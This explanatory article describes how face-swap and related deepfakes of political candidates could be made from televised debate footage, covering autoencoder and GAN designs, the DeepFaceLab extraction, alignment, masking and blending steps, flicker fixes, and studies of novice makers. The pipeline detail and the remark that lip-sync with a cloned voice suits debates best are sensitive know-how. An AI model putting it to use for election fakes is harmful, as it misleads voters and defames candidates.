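# Face-swap deepfakes of political candidates in televised debates: how they are made and what they do to elections

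## What is a face-swap deepfake, and why does debate footage suit it?

Suppose that the morning after a live televised debate, a clip circulates in which one candidate frowns, nods and talks exactly as on the night, in the same suit and with the same voice, but has the other candidate's face. Making something like this no longer takes a film studio. In *From Autoencoders to CycleGAN*, Guo (2025) took about 1,000 face frames from a video of a 2024 US presidential debate, about 500 for each of two people, and published still pictures of the altered faces.

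The clip is a face swap, meaning that software has replaced the face in a real video with another person's while keeping the original movements and expressions. The inserted face is called the source face, and the footage it goes into is the target video. Here the source face belongs to the candidate on the right, and the target video shows the candidate on the left. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* that a good swap takes only identity from the source, while pose, expression, lighting and background all come from the target. The replaced area is fairly small. Farid (2022) writes in *Creating, Using, Misusing, and Detecting Deep Fakes* that it runs from eyebrows to chin and from cheek to cheek, so the hair, neck, hands and suit stay as the camera recorded them.

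"Deepfake" is the wider word. It covers any video, audio or image of a person that someone has made or altered with machine learning so that it looks or sounds real. The name joins "deep learning" to "fake", and Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, trace its notoriety to a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who in late 2017 was posting pornographic videos with celebrities' faces swapped in. That origin still colours the term. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2025), in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?*, went through 826 academic papers, found a definition in 659 of them, and counted 95.3% that included the transfer of one identity onto another. (A language model did the sorting, with human review of the cases where its reasoning and its answer disagreed, and the category also takes in transfers of a voice. So the figure shows a strong habit of thought and shouldn't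 be read as a precise share for face swaps.)

### Other ways to fake the same moment

The habit is a problem for anyone reading about elections, because many political "deepfakes" involve no face swap. *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) sorts deepfake techniques by what they manipulate in a video: identity, facial movement or the entire picture. With ordinary editing added, these are the possibilities for a debate clip:

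| Technique | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Whose face appears | Movements, expressions, hair, body, words, voice, setting |
| Reenactment | How the candidate's own face moves, sometimes with the whole head | Who the candidate is; usually the body and the setting |
| Lip-sync (the form of reenactment that changes only the mouth) | The mouth and the skin around it, to fit new speech | Eyes, hair, body, setting |
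| Fully generated video | Everything: a model produces the whole scene | Nothing, since no filmed original lies underneath |
| Cheapfake | The cut, speed or caption of a recording | The face itself, and usually the words |

In reenactment, a performer faces a camera and the candidate's face on screen copies the performer's expressions. (Mirsky and Lee call this performer the "source", which is different from the source face in a swap.) Lip-sync can work without a performer. The best-known early system, described in *Synthesizing Obama* (Suwajanakorn, Seitz and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017), generated a mouth to match audio of Barack Obama speaking and took his eyes, head, torso and background from existing footage.

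Fully generated video is the newest of these threats. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shift from tampering with evidence to fabricating events, such as a debate that never took place, set in a hall that doesn't exist. Cheapfakes use much simpler techniques. The term comes from Paris and Donovan's *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, which points out that successful deception has never needed machine learning. Slowed or sped-up footage, a false context or a lookalike is often enough.

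The labels describe what appears on screen, which doesn't always show what tool was used. In 2018 the actor and director Jordan Peele made a public-service video in which Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Farid classifies it as lip-sync, while Mirsky and Lee report that its makers used FakeApp, the face-swapping program that came out of the Reddit episode. Both can be right, because Farid's label describes the result rather than the software. Gazis and colleagues add that current productions routinely mix generated parts with conventional compositing and retouching, so a single clip can fit more than one row of the table.

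### Networks, autoencoders and GANs

All the techniques in the table except the cheapfake use neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called *weights*. The network receives a picture as a grid of numbers that record the colour of each pixel. Each layer of simple units multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. The last layer outputs numbers that may be a single score or a complete new picture.

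A network's weights determine what it does, and training sets those weights. The training program runs an example through the network and uses a formula called the *loss* to measure how far the output is from the desired one. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next example. It repeats this process many thousands of times.

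For face swapping, the desired image usually doesn't exist, because nobody has a photograph of one candidate making exactly the same frown as the other, at the same angle and in the same light. Mirsky and Lee describe collecting such matched pairs as laborious and sometimes impractical. Two designs help address the lack of pairs.

An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the picture it is given, so it needs no second picture as a target. Its encoder compresses a face into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the face from that code. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so training pushes it towards a summary of what matters for rebuilding the face. The original deepfake method, as Li and colleagues outline it, uses one shared encoder for two people and a separate decoder for each. If a frame of the left-hand candidate goes through the encoder and then through the right-hand candidate's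 decoder, the result is the right-hand candidate's face with the left-hand candidate's expression. The drawback is that each new pair of people needs its own training.

Autoencoders tend to produce blurry images. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, addresses this by training two networks against each other. The generator makes pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell them apart from real ones. As the discriminator improves, it gets better at detecting flaws such as smeared skin or missing eyelashes, so the generator has to produce more realistic pictures. In theory, training ends when the discriminator does no better than chance, and the maker then discards it and keeps the generator. In the textbook version, the generator starts from random noise and creates a face that belongs to nobody, but for altering debate footage, as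 Guo notes, it starts from an existing picture and transforms it.

### What a debate offers

Both designs learn from examples, so their results depend heavily on the images used to train them. *Automated Coding of Televised Leader Displays* (Joo, Bucy and Seidel, 2019) describes the qualities that make debate footage useful raw material, though its purpose was to have a computer log the expressions and gestures in the first Trump–Clinton debate of 2016. The candidates keep fairly fixed positions at podiums or a table, against an unchanging background. The view is well lit and unobstructed, and they face the camera more or less continuously, apart from glances at their notes or opponent.

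Suwajanakorn and colleagues listed what makes ordinary footage of public figures hard to use: faces in near-profile, faces that fill little of the frame, and light, clothes, hair and make-up that differ between interviews. They chose Obama's weekly addresses because the 17 hours of footage avoided most of these problems, showing a large, centred face looking into the lens. Debate footage is not quite as uniform, but it keeps clothes, hair, make-up and studio light constant for a whole evening. It does so for two people at once, which helps if someone wants to swap their faces.

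Debate footage is also plentiful. Boussalis, Coan and colleagues (2020) obtained full-length videos of debates from four German national elections between 2005 and 2017, and used software to extract facial emotion and vocal pitch from them. Getting enough footage is not very difficult anyway. When Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) made face swaps of five US politicians to test a detection method in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, they trained each network on roughly 5,000 images per politician, which is less than three minutes of video at thirty frames a second. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and Farid writes that swaps work best with many images of the source face in different poses and expressions. A long debate provides a fair range of these, because the candidate listens, smiles, objects and loses patience.

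A debate only adds to the large amount of footage that already exists of presidents and party leaders. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) assumes that hours of video of a few world leaders are available online, and treats anyone else as a harder case. A televised debate may well be the longest steady recording of a candidate for a lesser office.

The last advantage is that familiar staging makes a fake more believable to viewers. NPR's *Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (August 2026) examined a wave of fake monologues by late-night television hosts such as Jimmy Kimmel. NPR explained that hosts are easier to fake than singers or actors because they stand or sit in one place and talk to the camera, and because there are many good recordings of their voices. Farid told NPR that he could often animate a single image of a host, given fifteen seconds of voice and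 a script. Jed Rosenzweig, who edits a publication about late-night television, said that Kimmel really does talk about politics on that set and that clips of it appear every day, which gives a fake "a kind of camouflage". Some of the videos drew hundreds of thousands of views despite flaws that Rosenzweig described. The gestures are odd, and the host vanishes after about ten seconds while a cloned voice (synthetic speech that imitates a particular person) continues over news footage.

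None of that is face swapping. Farid described a still image set in motion to fit a script, which is closer to reenactment. The point about staging also applies to debates, though less strongly. Viewers recognize a debate at once from the podiums, flags and network logo, and one short extract looks like any other. The point is weaker for debates because a presidential debate happens only a few times in a campaign, while Kimmel makes a new monologue most nights and hardly anyone could say offhand whether a given one aired.

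### What gets in the way

The same broadcasts also have features that make a face swap harder. US networks now show both candidates in a continuous split screen, whether or not they are speaking, as Joo and colleagues describe, so each face takes up less of the picture. If the two candidates' faces are swapped with each other, each borrowed face also appears right beside its owner, which makes the swap easy to spot.

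Candidates also turn to look at each other, and a head in profile hides half of the facial detail the network uses. Guo's system failed on faces turned more than 60 degrees from the camera, on heavily covered faces and in harsh light. Covered faces are a persistent problem for the field. Mirsky and Lee note that a hand, hair or glasses in front of a face can leave cropped or inconsistent features, and a podium microphone could do the same. They also explain that a swap that looks fine as a still can flicker as a video because most networks process each frame separately, with no information about the one before. Town-hall debates are harder to fake in almost all these respects, since the candidates walk about and other people fill the background.

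Millions of people watch the original debate, and many copies of it survive. Ahead of one season of US general-election debates, Cambridge University Press noted that the networks would share a common feed from C-SPAN, the public-affairs broadcaster. Anyone who doubts a debate clip can in principle find the same minute in another copy, which is seldom possible for a clip said to come from a private meeting.

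### A new face with the old voice

Even a flawless swap would be limited in a more basic way, because it changes the face but not the audio. In the clip from the beginning, the candidate on the right appears to make the other candidate's promises with the other candidate's voice, hair and hands. Viewers who know the two will laugh or be puzzled, but few will conclude that the candidate on the right has changed position on taxes.

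According to Farid, face swaps are most convincing when the person in the target video already resembles the source in hair, body and voice, as in the TikTok account that puts Tom Cruise's face on a skilled imitator. Farid's example of the least convincing kind is the clip that puts Nicolas Cage's face on Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*. Swapping the faces of two well-known candidates would look much more like the Cage clip. Some political swaps are openly fake in this way. TheGrio's *Trump tweets bizarre campaign video mocking Obama, Biden* (2020) reported that in April 2020 Donald Trump shared a campaign video that mocked Joe Biden by putting Obama's face on an actor from an insurance advertisement. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive clips are only a fraction of political deepfakes.

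A maker who does want to deceive can get the words and the voice from an impersonator. Agarwal and colleagues made their test material this way, placing each politician's face over video of a comedian who already imitated that politician. Mirsky and Lee call a swap onto a lookalike a short-cut to full reenactment. The debate recording then supplies the source face instead of the target video, which is the impersonator's performance. However, suitable impersonators are scarcer than footage of politicians. For their five politicians, Agarwal and colleagues collected about 48 hours of genuine video and only about two and a half hours of comedians, though they were building a test set, not surveying all the available footage. A comedian's studio also doesn't look like a debate stage.

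The other method, which is not a face swap, keeps the candidate's own face and alters the mouth to match a cloned voice. The debate serves directly as the target video, so the hair, the suit, the podium and the opponent's expression are all genuine. This seems to be the better use of debate footage for making a candidate appear to say something they never said.

A fake reaction shot would not need an imitated voice, because the candidate is silent. During the Harris–Trump debate of September 2024, viewers could read the candidates' faces while their microphones were off (NPR, *Facial expressions spoke volumes when mics were muted in the presidential debate*, 2024). A face swap would still show the wrong hair and shoulders, but reenactment could in principle turn a candidate's own patient look into a sneer.

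## What steps turn debate footage into an altered clip?

The maker of a clip may want to replace one candidate's frowning, tilted face with an opponent's face wearing the same frown. The neural network that produces the new face receives only a small square picture, so ordinary image processing has to fit the original face into that square and put the new face back into the frame. This processing causes many of the faults that give a bad swap away. *Celeb-DF* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that early collections of face swaps contained blurry faces, visible seams, mismatched colours, leftover parts of the original face and faces pointing the wrong way. The seams and leftover parts come from stages outside the network, and the mismatched colours come partly from those stages.

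*DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gives the classic description of the process. The paper presents an open-source program of the same name, which it calls the dominant face-swapping tool of its day, and divides the program's work into extraction, training and conversion. Extraction turns the footage of both people into sets of face pictures. The training stage adjusts a neural network using those sets. Conversion then runs the faces in the target video through the trained network and puts the results back into the frames.

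### Getting the face out of the frame

A video file usually stores some frames whole and records the rest mainly as changes from neighbouring frames, so the first step is to decode it into numbered still images. Decoding doesn't restore fine skin texture that the broadcast's compression removed, and a head that moved during the exposure stays blurred.

A face detector draws a rectangle around each face in the still, so the later stages don't process the flags, the podiums and the moderator's desk. In a split screen, a person or program must also work out which rectangle belongs to which candidate. If the detector misses the frowning face, there is nothing to replace, and the left-hand candidate's own face appears for a thirtieth of a second. False detections also do harm, because they end up among the training pictures. Petrov and colleagues warn that faces taken straight from video always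 include some of this noise, and their program has tools for removing it.

The rectangle gives the rough place and size of the face but not its tilt, so another network finds the coordinates of *landmarks* inside it, which are fixed points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. A standard set has 68 of them. The positions can be slightly wrong, and on a face in profile many are guesses. Even small errors matter, and Petrov and colleagues concluded after many failed attempts that landmarks were the key to a steady result.

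Alignment uses the landmarks to turn every face upright and bring it to the same size. Without it, the network would have to learn the same frown at every size, angle and position on the screen. The software compares the detected landmarks with a template, which holds the standard position for each one, and looks for a rotation, a scaling and a shift that carry the first set onto the second:

*q* = *s R p* + *t*

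Here *p* is a landmark's position (*x*, *y*) in the frame and *q* is its position after the move. *R* rotates the point through an angle θ, which gives (*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ). The number *s* enlarges or shrinks the result, and *t* shifts it sideways and up or down. No candidate has exactly the template's proportions, so the landmarks won't all match the template's. The software therefore uses the values of *s*, θ and *t* that minimize the sum of the squared distances between the moved landmarks and the template's. DeepFaceLab calculates these values directly, using a method that Shinji Umeyama published in 1991.

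As an example with just two points, suppose the candidate's eyes are at (900, 400) and (948, 414), in pixels from the top left corner. They are 50 pixels apart, on a line that slopes by about 16 degrees. In the template, they are level and 100 pixels apart, at (78, 100) and (178, 100). The software has to double the size (*s* = 2), turn the face back by 16 degrees and then shift it by *t* = (−1874, −164).

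The formula only rotates, scales and shifts the face, so its shape and expression stay the same. It can't turn a face towards the camera, so a tilted profile becomes upright but is still a profile.

The software then crops a square of fixed size around the aligned face. The basic method that Li, Yang and colleagues describe typically used squares 64 or 128 pixels wide, and they raised this to 256. Naruniec, Helminger and colleagues at Disney reached 1,024 in *High-Resolution Neural Face Swapping for Visual Effects* (2020). The fixed size suits the network, but a close-up larger than the square loses detail when it is shrunk to fit. The software also saves *s*, θ and *t*, which it will need again.

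The last preparation is a mask, a second picture of the same size that marks where the new face will go. Each of its pixels holds a number from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (use the new face). The simplest masks are outlines drawn around the landmarks. Li, Yang and colleagues found that some masks in the older collections were rectangles, while others ran from the eyebrows to the lower lip and left visible edges in the finished video. If a mask is too small, the original eyebrows can remain visible above the new ones.

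The mask also needs a hole wherever something is in front of the face, or the new face will cover it. In one of Naruniec and colleagues' failed examples, a hand in front of the face came out half transparent. DeepFaceLab offers a network that recognises hair, fingers and glasses and cuts them out of the mask, but it failed on some shots. The developers then added a tool that lets the user mark the correct outline by hand on a few pictures and train a new masking model on them. A candidate who often raises a finger in front of the chin could add a fair amount of this manual work.

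### Through the network and back

The network takes the aligned square showing the left-hand candidate's frown and produces a square of the same size, in which the right-hand candidate's face makes that frown at the same angle. The most common fault is a face that looks too soft. Petrov and colleagues write that nearly all systems of the time produced over-smooth faces without moles or wrinkles, so DeepFaceLab finishes its conversion with a second network that sharpens the face. Such a network adds plausible detail, which may include a mole the candidate doesn't have.

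The new face is upright and in the middle of its square, while the head it belongs on is tilted and somewhere in the left half of the screen. The software now runs the alignment formula backwards with the numbers it saved:

*p* = (1/*s*) *R*⁻¹ (*q* − *t*)

It undoes the shift, then turns the face the opposite way (*R*⁻¹ is the reverse rotation) and divides by the scale. In the example, the point (178, 100) goes back to (948, 414), where the second eye was. This works because the network has put the new eyes, nose and mouth where the old ones were in the square, so the same steps move them to the old features' original positions.

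Li and Lyu (2018), in *Exposing DeepFake Videos By Detecting Face Warping Artifacts*, explain that the network makes faces of one fixed size, which the software must then stretch, shrink and rotate to fit each head. This leaves the face at a different resolution from the neck and hair around it, and their detection method looks for that difference. The head also keeps its original outline, so a narrow face on a broad head still has broad cheeks around it. Naruniec and colleagues list this as a limit of every method they examined.

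The next step is colour matching, because the new face still has the complexion and lighting of the pictures it came from. A simple method compares the average colours of the two faces. If the new face has an average red value of 180 and the face it replaces has 165, the software subtracts 15 from the red value of every pixel in the new face, then adjusts green and blue the same way. The shared studio light of a debate makes this easier, but one correction for the whole face can't move a shadow from the left cheek to the right.

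Blending then combines the two pictures. *Face X-ray*, a Microsoft and Peking University paper on detection, gives the formula that most methods share, and it applies to each pixel separately:

output = mask × new face + (1 − mask) × original frame

In the middle of the face the mask is 1, so only the new face shows. On the ear it is 0, so the original frame is unchanged. Near the edge of the face it might be 0.25. If the new face has a brightness of 200 there and the original frame has 120, the result is 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140. *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) explains that a mask may also contain only zeros and ones. The image then switches from one face to the other between two neighbouring pixels, and any difference in colour shows up as a line.

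A soft edge hides the line between the new face and the original, but both faces show within the soft band. Where they differ, such as an old wrinkle under a new smooth cheek, a faint double image can appear. A wider band hides the colour difference better but shows more of the doubling.

DeepFaceLab uses a more elaborate method called Poisson blending. It keeps the differences between neighbouring pixels of the new face but recalculates the pixels' brightness so that the face's edge matches the surrounding frame. Naruniec and colleagues found that this can wash out the face when the lighting doesn't match. They split both pictures into layers from coarse to fine. They kept the original frame's coarsest layers, which carry the broad light and shade, and blended only the finer ones. When they kept too many of the original's layers, the old face began to show through the new one.

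### Back to moving pictures

Reassembly puts the finished frames back in order and encodes them as a video. If the frame rate is unchanged and no frames are missing, the debate's original soundtrack still matches the picture, and a plain face swap needs no other audio work. If the software dropped ten frames because it found no face in them, the rest of a 30-frame-per-second video would run a third of a second early and the lips would no longer match the words.

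New words need a cloned voice and lip-sync, which separate programs handle.

Some newer systems process video in short pieces instead of single frames, and pieces made independently tend to jump where they are joined. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025), which deals with face swaps for film production, uses a model that produces 81 frames at a time. That is 2.7 seconds of a debate at thirty frames a second, so a twenty-second clip needs eight pieces. The system avoids jumps by using the last finished frame of each piece to guide the start of the next.

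When a network swaps each frame separately, the faces don't quite match from one frame to the next, and the video flickers. The skin shimmers and the features tremble. Part of the trembling comes from errors in locating facial landmarks. Suppose the landmark finder places everything two pixels too far left in one frame and two pixels too far right in the next. The software uses the same landmarks to crop the face and to paste it back, so these errors would cancel if the network shifted its output by exactly as much as its input had shifted, but it doesn't quite do that. Naruniec and colleagues found that small differences in the input produce slightly different faces, and that the trembling becomes particularly obvious at 512 pixels and above, so higher-resolution swaps need steadier landmarks.

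Training does nothing about this if the loss scores each frame on its own. *Adaptive Tokenisation Via Temporal Redundancy Masking And Latent Inpainting* (2026) makes the point about a general video model that has nothing to do with face swaps: when training checks frames independently, nothing in it penalises inconsistency between them. An obvious answer is to add a penalty. Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues (2025), in *Face Deepfakes*, give one that some GANs use, the average squared difference between each output frame and the next:

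penalty = 1/(*T* − 1) × Σ ‖*G*ₜ − *G*ₜ₊₁‖²

*G*ₜ is the output at frame *t*, *T* is the number of frames, and the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring frames. Used alone, this formula gives its best score to a face that never moves, because it penalises a candidate's real mouth movements in the same way as flickering skin. The video model's paper suggests comparing *changes* instead, so that the output changes from one frame to the next by as much as the original footage did. This seems better for a debate, where the target video already shows how the face should move.

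### What smoothing costs

The alternative is to repair the flicker after training. *DiffMagicFace* (2026), a system for editing faces in real videos, averages pixel values over time to even out quick changes in brightness. If the average covers five frames, or a sixth of a second, the forehead hardly changes in that time and only the flicker disappears. But a mouth can go from closed to open in the same interval, and its average is a blur of lip and teeth. *HarmoVid* (2026), a paper on the lighting of people in video, shows this kind of loss in a comparison with an earlier flicker remover, which visibly lost detail in one example and failed to preserve the lighting in another.

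Smoothing the landmarks instead of the pixels avoids the blur. Li, Yang and colleagues did this with a Kalman smoother, a standard technique that weighs each measured position against the movement in the frames around it. However, the smoother can treat a sudden jerk of the head as an error, and the new face may then slide slightly on the head.

To stop facial landmarks from trembling, Naruniec and colleagues ran the landmark finder several times on the same frame, moving the starting rectangle slightly each time, and averaged the results. They report that this removed all visible trembling. Because the method doesn't combine different frames, it can't smear movement, but it takes longer to run and doesn't reduce flicker from other sources.

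Another option is to track motion before averaging. *VFace* (Baliah, Abeysinghe and colleagues, 2026) estimates where each part of the picture has moved between two frames, shifts the network's internal information about the earlier frame to match, and mixes some of it into the later one. Information about the lips in one frame is then combined with information about the lips in the other. The method has less information to use for teeth that have just appeared, because they have no counterpart in the earlier frame. Other recent systems process several frames together, which, according to *GaussianSwap* (2026), improves consistency but requires a lot of computing power.

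### What 162,000 frames are worth

A ninety-minute debate at thirty frames a second has 162,000 frames, more than the roughly 100,000 pictures that Petrov and colleagues give as DeepFaceLab's upper range. They say that large sets improve the results considerably, but most debate frames are nearly identical to the ones beside them. Keeping one frame per second leaves 5,400, and keeping one every ten seconds leaves 540, about as many as Guo used for each person in the 2024 debate experiment.

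Training works by correcting the network's errors, so near-identical frames add little. Thirty similar pictures of a candidate listening all adjust the network's weights in almost the same direction. They may even do some harm, since a network trained mostly on the listening face can reach a low average error while handling the rare laugh badly. Five hundred frames from across the debate could well be more useful than five thousand from a single answer.

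The gaps show up in the results. Naruniec and colleagues' swaps blurred on extreme profiles, which were scarce in the training pictures, and went wrong on expressions that some of the people had never made on camera. One volunteer appeared twice in their material, once under indoor lights and once outdoors, squinting in the sun. The network learned the outdoor set as a separate face, and the swaps made with it had narrower eyes. The obvious remedy is more footage with the missing views. A network can also borrow from other people, though. When the team trained one network on six people instead of two, it got better at closed eyes and stuck-out tongues that the source person had never shown. (They demonstrate this with example pictures and give no measurement of how large the gain was.)

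The near-copies also distort tests by making a network seem better at handling new pictures than it is. Researchers measure this ability by holding some frames back from training and testing the network on those. If they pick the test frames at random from all 162,000, frame 72,001 may be in the test set while frames 72,000 and 72,002, which are almost identical to it, are in the training set.

Woo (2026), in *The frame-level leakage trap*, measured the effect on a different task, separating the colours of surfaces from the light falling on them in an animated film. Three networks scored 1.6 to 2.0 decibels higher when frames from the same scene could appear in both the training and test sets, which makes the squared error look about a third smaller than it is. With longer training the advantage passed 10 decibels, a factor of ten in squared error. *Critical analysis on the reproducibility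 of visual quality assessment using deep features* (2020) describes the same mistake in software that rates video quality, where frames from one video were in both the training set and the set used to check the software.

Neither paper tested face swaps, so the size of the effect there could be quite different, but the cause is the same. A fairer test would hold back a whole section of the debate, and a test on another debate, with a different suit and different lights, would be fairer still. A high score on shuffled frames from one evening is weak evidence of how the network would do on the next one.

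### Who can carry out the steps?

Petrov and colleagues compare DeepFaceLab to a point-and-shoot camera, because users need only two videos and can follow the standard workflow. They also describe hand-drawn masks for difficult shots and recommend finishing the result in professional editing software. A beginner can therefore produce some kind of swap with the program, but a good one still takes judgement at several stages.

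Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, gave 39 university students two hours to make a deepfake of a research team member saying a sentence he had never said, using any tool they liked. The students had three hour-long videos of him and a short clip of someone else speaking the sentence. Nine students (23.1%) produced both fake video and fake audio, ten produced only one, and twenty produced neither. About half of the requests for help concerned software that wouldn't run properly, while only one in seven was about finding a suitable tool.

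In the second part, 29 of the students returned and had two hours to work with specified tools and tutorials. This time 17 of them (58.6%) finished. They cloned the voice, trimmed a piece of video to the same length and used a program to match the mouth movements to the new audio.

The improvement may not be due entirely to the tools, because these students had already spent two hours on the same task and ten of the original group were missing. The specified method was also lip-sync, which skips much of the work of a face swap. It needs no second person's face, and the students didn't have to train a network on two people. Even in the first part, where they could choose their method, only one of the 15 who produced a fake video used DeepFaceLab. The most popular choice, with five users, was a reenactment method. The 58.6% is therefore better evidence about making a candidate appear to say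 something than about swapping two candidates' faces.

Five reviewers, who knew that the videos might be fake, agreed that the clips from the second part looked realistic with the sound off, but they recognised all of them as fakes with the sound on. The voice only vaguely resembled the man's, and close inspection showed that the lips were slightly out of sync. The man had looked straight into the camera throughout his videos, which Mehta and colleagues consider an advantage that real footage may not offer. The two-hour limit was a disadvantage, since many students said they could have finished with more time.

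## How can a network learn to swap two faces without matched pictures?

Nobody has pictures of the two candidates making the same frown at the same angle in the same light, so there is no correct swap to train the network on. *RSGAN* (2018), a paper on swapping faces and hair, points out that photographing a real person before and after a face swap would require surgery.

A debate supplies two unmatched sets of pictures, one for each candidate. Learning from two such sets to turn one kind of picture into another is called *unpaired image translation*. The two classic solutions for faces date from 2017. Newer methods have overtaken both, but they still face some of the difficulties described here.

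### What matched pairs provide

The best-known system for paired translation is pix2pix, which Isola, Zhu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks*. Its training pictures come in pairs, such as a street map *x* and a real aerial photograph *y* of the same streets. The generator *G* turns the map into an artificial photograph, *G*(*x*), and part of the loss is the pixel-by-pixel difference between *G*(*x*) and *y*.

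That part alone gives blurry pictures. Suppose a roof on the map is equally likely to be dark (brightness 60) or light (180) in the photograph. A network that minimizes the squared error will give it a brightness of 120, which matches neither. Isola and colleagues used the absolute difference instead of the square, because it blurs less, and added a discriminator to make the result sharp. The discriminator scores small overlapping squares of the picture. It receives the map as well as the photograph, so it can reject a realistic photograph of the wrong streets.

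They tested how much this matters by generating street photographs from diagrams that labelled each area as road, car, tree and so on. Other software then tried to recognise the labelled things in the photographs. It got 57% of the pixels right when the discriminator had seen the diagrams. When the discriminator hadn't seen them, the software got 22% right, and the generator made nearly the same photograph every time. Adding the pixel-by-pixel comparison with the true photograph raised that 22% to 64%.

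Both safeguards need matched pairs. Without such pairs, the discriminator can check only that an output looks like the right-hand candidate, so the generator could produce the same convincing portrait for every frame of the debate and still pass.

An early method for swapping faces without matched pictures borrowed from software that repaints photographs in an artist's style. Korshunova, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Face-swap Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, treated a person's identity as the style, which their network learned from an unordered collection of photographs of that person. The network took pose, expression and lighting from the picture being altered. *Robust Deepfake On Unrestricted Media* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) lists separate losses for style, content and light in this system, none of which requires a photograph of the finished swap.

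### One encoder and two decoders

From here on, A is the left-hand candidate, whose frames make up the target video, and B is the right-hand candidate, who supplies the source face. The original deepfake autoencoder has one shared encoder, *Enc*, and a decoder for each person, *DecA* and *DecB*.

Training never compares a picture of A with a picture of B, so the two piles don't have to match. The program takes a frame *a* of candidate A, compresses it with Enc and rebuilds it with DecA. It compares the result with *a* itself, then adjusts the weights of Enc and DecA. Next it takes a frame *b* of candidate B and does the same with Enc and DecB. Over the whole training set, the loss is

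loss = average of ‖DecA(Enc(*a*)) − *a*‖ + average of ‖DecB(Enc(*b*)) − *b*‖

The double bars stand for the size of the difference between two pictures, and each average runs over all the frames of one candidate. To make the swap, the program simply sends a frame of A to the other decoder:

swapped face = DecB(Enc(*a*))

If the code had only three numbers, they might represent how far the head is turned, how wide the mouth is open and how much light comes from the left. Given the code (0.3, 0.8, 0.6), DecA would produce candidate A with that head angle, mouth opening and lighting, and DecB would produce candidate B with the same three features. Real codes are much longer, and their numbers don't have such clear meanings.

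The code describes pose and expression but leaves out whose face it is because its space is limited. DecA only ever draws candidate A, so its weights can store the shape of A's nose, and repeating that in the code would waste space. The code does have to carry whatever changes from frame to frame, which is mostly the angle, the expression and the light. Sharing the encoder also helps keep identity out of the code, because the same weights process both faces. A part of the network that detects an open mouth on A can do the same for B, which is simpler than learning a separate detector for each.

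The sharing is easy to miss in short descriptions. Le and colleagues describe two autoencoders, each trained on one person's video, whose decoders then change places. If the encoders had nothing in common, this would fail, because 0.8 might mean an open mouth in A's code and a tilted head in B's. In DeepFaceLab's basic design, as Petrov and colleagues describe it, the encoder and a middle network after it use the same weights for both people, and only the decoders are separate. (Le and colleagues also call this "paired training", which is confusing. They mean a pair of *people*, not matched pictures.)

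Petrov and colleagues found that the basic design doesn't carry over enough of the target video's lighting. Their alternative has two middle networks and a single decoder for both people. One middle network produces a general code for every face, and the other produces a special code only for faces from the target video, which shows candidate A. During training, the decoder receives both codes for each picture of A, and two copies of the general code for each picture of candidate B. To swap a frame of A, the program supplies that frame's general code twice, so the decoder draws B. Because one decoder has learned to draw both people, it reproduces the light on A's face better, and the results also follow the shape of A's face more closely.

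Research on image translation had arrived at a similar idea earlier in 2017. In *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017) note that two piles of pictures can be matched up in infinitely many ways, so the piles alone don't determine which picture belongs with which. They therefore built their system, UNIT, on the assumption that two corresponding pictures have the same code. For a street in sun and in rain, the code might record a car in front and trees behind. One generator would then paint the trees a lush green, and the other would paint them darker.

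UNIT has two encoders and two generators, and shares weights only in the layers nearest the code, which handle the picture's general content. It also adds a discriminator for each kind of picture. Liu and colleagues warn that, even with shared weights, the same number in the code could stand for different things in the two kinds of picture, because the network has no matched pairs to learn from. They rely on the discriminators to align the codes, and can add a further check by translating each picture to the other kind and back.

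### Two generators and a return trip

That further check is the core of CycleGAN, which Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) presented in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*. CycleGAN requires that a picture translated to the other kind and back match the original, a property called cycle consistency, but it doesn't assume a shared code. Zhu and colleagues compare this to translating a sentence from English into French and back. They translated between horses and zebras, paintings and photographs, and summer and winter landscapes, but the method applies to any two sets of pictures.

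There are four networks. Generator *G* turns pictures of A into pictures of B, and generator *F* turns pictures of B into pictures of A. The discriminator *DiscB* looks at a picture and gives a number between 0 (fake) and 1 (a genuine picture of B), and *DiscA* does the same for A. The adversarial loss for *G* and DiscB is

adversarial loss (B) = average of log DiscB(*b*) + average of log(1 − DiscB(*G*(*a*)))

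The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of a number near 0 is a large negative number, so the loss is close to 0 when DiscB scores genuine pictures near 1 and fakes near 0. Training adjusts DiscB to raise this loss and *G* to lower it. If the fakes become so good that DiscB can only output 0.5 for every picture, the loss is log 0.5 + log 0.5, or about −1.39. The same formula applies to *F* and DiscA, with the roles exchanged.

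The cycle loss measures what the return trip has changed:

cycle loss = average of ‖*F*(*G*(*a*)) − *a*‖ + average of ‖*G*(*F*(*b*)) − *b*‖

Here the double bars add up the absolute differences between pixels. The full loss puts the parts together:

total = adversarial loss (A) + adversarial loss (B) + λ × cycle loss

Zhu and colleagues set λ, the weight given to the return trip, to 10. In practice they replaced the logarithms with squared errors, which made training steadier.

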